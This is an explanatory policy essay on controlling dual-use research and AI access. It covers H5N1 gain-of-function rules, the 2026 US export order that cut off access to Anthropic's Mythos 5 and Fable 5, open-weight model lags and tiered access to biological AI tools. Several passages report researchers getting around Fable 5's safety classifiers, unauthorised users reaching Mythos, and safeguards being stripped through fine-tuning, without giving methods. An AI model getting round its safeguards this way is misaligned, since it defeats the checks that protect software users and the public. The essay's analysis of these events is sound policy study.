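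Ehrlich blamed the failure mainly on timing. Experts had identified this type of research as risky in 2004, but NIH did not plan how to handle the results until the papers were nearly ready to print. Secrecy made matters worse, because board members could not correct inaccurate leaks without breaking confidentiality. Ehrlich also saw a conflict of interest, since an agency that funds research has a stake in promoting it. She proposed an independent presidential commission with its own staff, in which the agency that funded a study would have only a limited role in discussing it.

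There is no public evidence that anyone used the papers to make a weapon, but this does not settle the argument, because Keim and his colleagues were worried about a rare catastrophe. Ehrlich's criticism is more persuasive, because by the time the board saw the papers, other scientists had seen them too, and every remaining choice had serious drawbacks.

### Moratoria and funding rules

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government, meanwhile, began to intervene earlier, when scientists applied for money. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules up to 2024:

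| Year | US policy |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Funding agencies must review work on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment |
| 2013 | The health department sets conditions for funding work that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and later adds H7N9 |
| 2014 | After accidents at federal laboratories, the government pauses funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
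| 2017 | The health department adopts a special review for research that could create or enhance pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | A single policy covers both pandemic pathogens and other research that people could misuse |

When NIH first applied the 2012 policy, it found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins. It judged ten of them to be of concern, and seven of those involved influenza. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on a small number of projects, though a list of named pathogens misses dangerous work on anything else.

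The 2013 rules required that the new virus be one that could also arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because if a virus would never have appeared on its own, the research protects people against a threat that only the research has created. He criticises the 2024 policy for dropping it.

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" projects, which could make a pathogen more harmful, and to write stricter rules, which the government published in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that the rules cover all pathogens and ban federal funding for seven kinds of research. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade the immune system and reviving an extinct one, such as the 1918 influenza virus. A separate board will assess doubtful projects,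 so the agency that wants to fund them will no longer decide alone. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for five years.

Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it aims to discourage infectious-disease research generally. About half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This suggests the restrictions already reach well beyond the pandemic risks that prompted them.

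Fouchier and Kawaoka would probably get no federal money for their experiments today. A scientist with private funding could still do similar work, because the policy applies only to federal money. To cover private research, the government would need a new law or new regulations under existing laws, as Epstein wrote of the 2024 policy. The government plans to ask Congress for a new law. Funding rules also help little when a dangerous result is unexpected, or when it comes from a laboratory abroad using another country's money.

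## Access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

In 2012 the Dutch government used an export licence to control a scientific paper. In June 2026 the United States used export law to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though users never received the models themselves. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models worldwide. The US government relaxed the order after two weeks and withdrew it on 30 June.

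Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and European governments had been asking for access since the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 9 June | A small group of partners (Mythos 5) | The public |
| 12 June | No customers for Mythos 5; some early partners kept Mythos Preview | Nobody |
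| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5) | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved American organisations | The public |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency also has Mythos 5 | The public |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software.

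Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to Mythos. A small group of unauthorised users from a private online forum still got in on launch day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

Anthropic soon wanted to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120. In late April an official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed this, partly because of the risk of misuse. Anthropic also might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing service for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). That month OpenAI offered thousands of vetted defenders a cybersecurity model less capable than Mythos.

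On 2 June, after weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project. They included power, water and healthcare providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and Samsung were reportedly among the new members (9to5Mac, 2026).

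### What defenders gained

By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also used it to find a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The programs' maintainers have fixed both flaws.

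Some of this benefit reaches countries without access to Mythos, because anyone who installs the repaired version of OpenBSD is safer. But the partners decide what to examine, and they start with their own systems, so a program that only European banks use may not be examined. Outsiders also don't hear about a flaw until someone has repaired it, which protects them from attackers but prevents them from taking precautions in the meantime.

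By June, Anthropic thought that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. Organisations now struggled to check the model's reports, tell the right people and install fixes. A small hospital with no security staff would therefore gain little from access to Mythos unless it also had help with the fixes.

The figures come from Anthropic, which was promoting the model and considering a stock-market listing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play", though he shared others' alarm about what such models could do. Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. His test suggests that organisations without Mythos could do some of the same work, although recognising a flaw that somebody has already located may be easier than finding it in a large program.

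### Europe's negotiations for access

The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access to Mythos. They had learned that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services used every day, but no European institution could see the findings. They objected to the lack of information as much as the lack of access to the model, since a central bank can't judge the danger to its banks without knowing where the weaknesses are.

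Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The European Commission warned that it would obtain access if necessary once its enforcement powers over AI companies began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

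Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company then invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU institution to take part. But according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to agree on a secure way of using the model. ENISA still did not have access when the US government intervened less than two weeks later.

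### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, including smaller AI systems that checked requests and blocked those that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software flaws.

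The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), presents both accounts.

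In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to want Fable 5 redeployed. If the results are right, the order kept little from attackers, who could still use the other models.

The government had grounds for caution. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a bypass that worked for many kinds of request would have given the public much of what Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. A ban based on nationality was still a strange response, because an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could.

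Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not target. Other businesses had built the models into their own products, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might have to stop its foreign staff from using the models through such products (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

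Some early partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that these included two American companies, Cisco and Dragos. The government's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may explain why the older model remained available. ENISA, however, learned that it would no longer get access. Anthropic still decided who could keep Mythos Preview, and it did not explain how it chose.

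### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the department cited:

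- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered a programmer in Canada as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner.

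The first provision is broader, but the government still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, as it did with the H5N1 papers. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a person who uses a hosted model sees its answers but not its code or weights.

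The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought the department did not already have that power.

The government could answer that access sometimes transfers technology. A rival can send a model a very large number of questions and use the answers to train its own, a method called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this probably isn't enough to make access a transfer, because the regulations let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an individual answer might count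 as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but the order also stopped a foreign student from using Fable 5 to write an essay.

Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, and the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. A control on model weights would have had a stronger legal basis, since the weights are the technology itself. The Biden administration introduced one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to sending weights abroad, so a developer could still serve foreign customers from weights kept on its own computers. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the rule did not restrict open-weight models, because nobody can contain weights after publication.

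The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and has not enforced it. In June 2026 the administration imposed a control on two models that affected far more people. The United States also acted alone, whereas members of the Australia Group agree on which pathogens to control.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government, arguing that the order exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

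### The exemption and the withdrawal

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not.

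The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days vetted organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the safer one. That makes sense only if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

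The government lifted its controls on 30 June. DW, citing Reuters, reported that in his letter Lutnick tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks. The company also promised to let the government test important new models before release, to warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to restore access for foreign partners. Foreign organisations that had passed Anthropic's security checks now also needed the government's agreement, even though the formal licence requirement had ended.

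### The G7 discussion

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the ban. Diplomats described the idea in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), and one said the partners could be countries or companies.

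If a country were the trusted partner, its government might be able to decide which hospitals and banks needed the model most. If the partners were individual companies, the United States could pick them one at a time, and large multinationals would probably qualify more easily than regional water suppliers.

President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States would both benefit if the EU used the best models, since their financial systems were connected. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks, but the summit ended without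 an agreed scheme. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced models could affect financial stability.

French officials also thought it dangerous to refuse access to allies who needed better tools to protect energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*). In mid-June, no European bank had access to Mythos. The French concern is reasonable, although it is hard to tell whether the wait left any particular European system open to attack.

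Countries outside the G7 and the EU were less likely to join such a scheme. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with and without access. Most countries depend on some American technology, and some prefer China's openly available models. The article also argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes would leave governments with less shared evidence in an international crisis, such as a financial crash partly caused by AI.

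The gap could quickly become dangerous. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Attackers could then use such models against any country, including countries that had never been able to use one for defence.

### OpenAI and the voluntary framework

President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before the export controls. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government would choose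 those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

OpenAI was ready to release its next model, GPT-5.6, before this framework existed, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI planned to begin with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026).

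OpenAI agreed, but when the limited release began on 26 June, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. At the G7 nine days earlier, Altman had urged governments not to leave the rules to AI companies. Wanting governments to set rules is consistent with objecting to officials approving customers before any rules exist.

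The government cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only", since any developer that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. The Center often criticizes the administration, but its reasoning is sound, because a company that faces a sudden worldwide shutdown has little freedom to decline. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

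Anthropic similarly supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. The company had other reasons to distrust case-by-case decisions. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.

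The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so a foreign government or company that wants to become a trusted partner cannot look up the requirements.

### Foreign access since July

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after it offered the agency access. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The US order accounts for less than three weeks of the Mythos delay. The EU and Anthropic also spent months negotiating what kind of access the agency would get.

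The EU's AI Act gave the Commission enforceable powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, between Anthropic's offer and ENISA's first tests. The Commission has not said whether these powers helped bring about the tests. They let regulators examine a model for risks, but they don't entitle a European bank to use the model on its own software.

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not have 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A foreign agency with access to one version can therefore still lack access to the next.

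Anthropic has since made Mythos available to more defenders. In August it added Mythos 5 to a product that scans customers' software for flaws and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members are moving into the programme, which includes Mythos 5.1.

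The Commission and ENISA are drafting their own plan for access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. In early June, ENISA could not immediately accept Anthropic's offer because the EU had no secure arrangement for using Mythos. A working platform could shorten the wait for the next model if the developer and the US government agree to share it.

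## Downloadable models: open weights and biological AI tools

Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because its users had never held the weights, but nobody could do that to an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting a closed model keeps its abilities scarce for a limited time. Biologists have a similar problem because many AI tools trained on genes and proteins are already free to download.

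### What developers give up when they publish weights

After researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could apply a new filter to every user. If the weights had been public, existing copies would have kept working without the filter, nobody would have logged their use, and users could have removed the other safeguards.

An open model may have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

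Closed models have a milder form of this weakness. Researchers have also stripped safeguards from hosted models whose developers let customers fine-tune them (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A host can at least screen the customer's training data or stop offering the service.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

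The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026. That figure was for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

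Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag because developers can prepare for them. Raschka points out that developers of closed models may also reach a score well before they release the model, which would make their true lead longer.

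### How long a restriction can hold

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, became available for anyone to download 148 days later. A complete ban on Fable 5 would therefore have kept that level of general ability from the public for about five months, or longer if the ban had also slowed Moonshot down. A ban might have slowed Moonshot by preventing it from training its own model on Fable 5's answers.

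Five months is longer than the lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro because open models improve in jumps. A closed model can stay ahead for months until one large open release overtakes it and several other closed models.

The lag suggests that open models will take a little longer to catch up in hacking ability. Mythos 5 also dates from 9 June. If an open model takes six to seven months to match it, one will arrive between early December 2026 and early January 2027. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, when almost half of that period had passed. Defenders depend on the time that remains once they have access, because they still have to find flaws and install repairs.

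A half-year head start over freely available models is worth having, because Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in arguing that, because of those models, it no longer matters who has Mythos.

But security fixes can also help attackers. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes in the Firefox browser's public code into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start is therefore worth most to organisations that install updates quickly.

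These estimates also assume that developers will keep publishing their best weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. These companies could withhold some abilities, either by choice or because their government requires it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made such a choice in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as the company's most capable open-weight release and describes how the company reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights.

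*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had to make the target program run code that the model chose. The released version succeeded on 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

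*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. Further training had added 57.5 percentage points, and the removal cut 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still gets a model far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Outsiders can test the released weights, but they can't check the comparison, because Moonshot designed the test and hasn't released the other version. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has tested the older Kimi K3 on a different benchmark, where it scored 32% and beat GLM-5.2.

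Moonshot said it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Comparing open models with closed ones sets no fixed limit on hacking ability, because the level Moonshot would consider acceptable rises three months after a closed developer releases a better hacking model.

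### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order against Anthropic in June, by contrast, had treated use of a hosted model as an export.

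The draft exempts technologies already made public through open-source releases or papers, which is sensible because licensing can't undo their release. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

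The simplified process could matter more than the exemption because it would give Chinese officials a chance to stop a listed model before its developer published the weights, which is the only time a control on weights can work. It could also have a large effect abroad. If Chinese developers had kept their best weights private, the leading open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and the general lag would have been about six months instead of three.

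Foreign users would have no say in those decisions. A government that turned to Chinese open models because it feared losing access to American ones would keep the versions it had downloaded, but it might not get later versions.

### Whether restriction deepens dependence

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries can't train a leading model and that open weights are one of their few ways to build AI they control. He cites research that found large public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of them. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. If developers withhold their weights, other countries must send their data to foreign companies, which can raise prices or cut them off.

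He also argues that restriction can make misuse harder to see. People who can't get an approved model may use an unapproved one, buy smuggled chips or move to a provider that regulators can't inspect. His evidence includes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

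This evidence is indirect, because the smuggling case shows that people evade controls on chips and the survey is about office rules. Neither measures what users do when a developer keeps a model's weights private. But anyone who wants a model with few restrictions can already download one, and GLM-5.2's failure to refuse harmful requests suggests that some users would end up with weaker safeguards.

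The main reply is that not everyone can run a model whose weights are published. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they need 2.8 terabytes of memory, about 175 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A small hospital or university would have to rent foreign computers to run it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) argues that hosted access can reach more people, because the host supplies the computers and much of the technical skill.

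Hosted access still leaves users dependent on the host, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Smaller open models run on ordinary servers and are good enough for many tasks, so countries can gain some independence without the most capable weights. Dependence is therefore a much stronger reason to openly release ordinary models than those with unusual hacking or biological abilities. For models with those abilities, a country without the weights would need some assurance that nobody will cut off its hosted access for political reasons.

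Gomes would keep weights open and put controls into the hardware instead, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body to oversee them. Chips already in use lack these features, so it would be many years before his system could cover every computer.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

Biological AI tools learn from genetic sequences, protein structures or laboratory results instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a virus or to design a new protein. A tool that helps vaccine makers anticipate a dangerous variant might also help someone create one.

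Developers have not generally kept the riskier tools closed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a survey that identified 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for causing harm and how easy it was to obtain.

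Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. They propose four risk levels and match each to the checks a user should pass. Hosted access requires one step less checking than downloading, because the host can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
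|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
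| 4, high | Learned from genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

A developer might confirm a user's affiliation by checking an institutional email address. It might confirm the user's reason for access by calling them or asking for government identification, and by looking for publications or other links to science. A user with a specific project might have to show a grant or name a colleague who knows about the work. Licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 should forbid users to pass the tools on.

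NTI based its checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order, but those companies often ask for more when a customer orders a dangerous sequence, including signed approval from a biosafety officer. NTI's checks are lighter because a computer tool supplies only a design, and its user still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

The framework relies on developers to assess their own tools, and many lack the expertise. It also allows some users to download even level 4 models. A licence can forbid copying, but if one approved user leaks the weights, the developer can't get them back. For level 4 models, it would be safer to offer only hosted access, even to people with a specific project.

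Scientists in poorer countries could have trouble passing the checks. Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy tests tend to favour well-known institutions, and some of their interviewees wanted a human reviewer and free or cheap access. They also report that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government.

Academic promotion is another obstacle to restricting access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that these committees reward publicly released code and weights and would rarely give the same credit for a restricted tool. A restricted tool also costs money to host for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting, which would help with the costs but not with promotion.

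In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a similar three-tier scheme, modelled on the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering. They argue that screening a tool's output can't replace checks on its users, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

### Keeping dangerous data out of training

A developer can also try to make a model safe enough to publish by leaving certain data out of its training. The training data for ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, fungi and animals. It performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

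Excluding dangerous data from training works less well once a model's weights are public. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses that were not in its training data, and gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The researchers could do this because others had already published the missing data. Leaving data out therefore protects an open model only if users can't easily get the data and fine-tune the model on it.

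*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes to restrict the data themselves. It sorts newly created data into five levels:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Users would get managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads.
- Level 2 covers data on traits such as the range of species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
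- Level 3 covers data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and drugs.
- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would bring their software to the data inside a secure computer system and take out only results that someone had checked. They could train a model there but could not export its weights if the data were highly hazardous. The African proposal for the WHO Pandemic Agreement would need a similar rule.

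The scheme assumes that a model needs laboratory results as well as sequences to learn what makes a virus dangerous. Its designers acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If such models improve enough, restricting laboratory results will achieve much less, because so many sequences are already public.

### The conflict with open sequence data

Every new influenza or coronavirus sequence would fall into level 1. The large open databases would have to register users or stop accepting these sequences. That would suit the developing countries that want registration under the Pandemic Agreement, but it would be a setback for the EU.

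Level 3 could cause more trouble for vaccine makers. It appears to cover the antibody tests that WHO collaborating centres run to help choose each season's influenza vaccine, because they show how a human virus escapes immunity. Unless the rules exempted this work or approved the network's laboratories in advance, they could slow the exchange that governments spent four years restoring after Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1.

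The designers would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would help once governments recognised an emergency, but the first sequences often arrive earlier, when a few patients are ill and nobody knows whether the virus will spread. Somebody would have to decide within hours that the exemption applied. Lifting the restrictions also can't be undone, because once the outbreak ended, AI developers could keep the data they had already downloaded.

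The conflict would be smaller if governments restricted only level 4 and the most hazardous parts of level 3, leaving ordinary sequences unrestricted. Disease surveillance needs new sequences every week but rarely needs data on artificially enhanced viruses. However, developers could still train models on the sequences of human viruses, as the researchers did with Evo 2.

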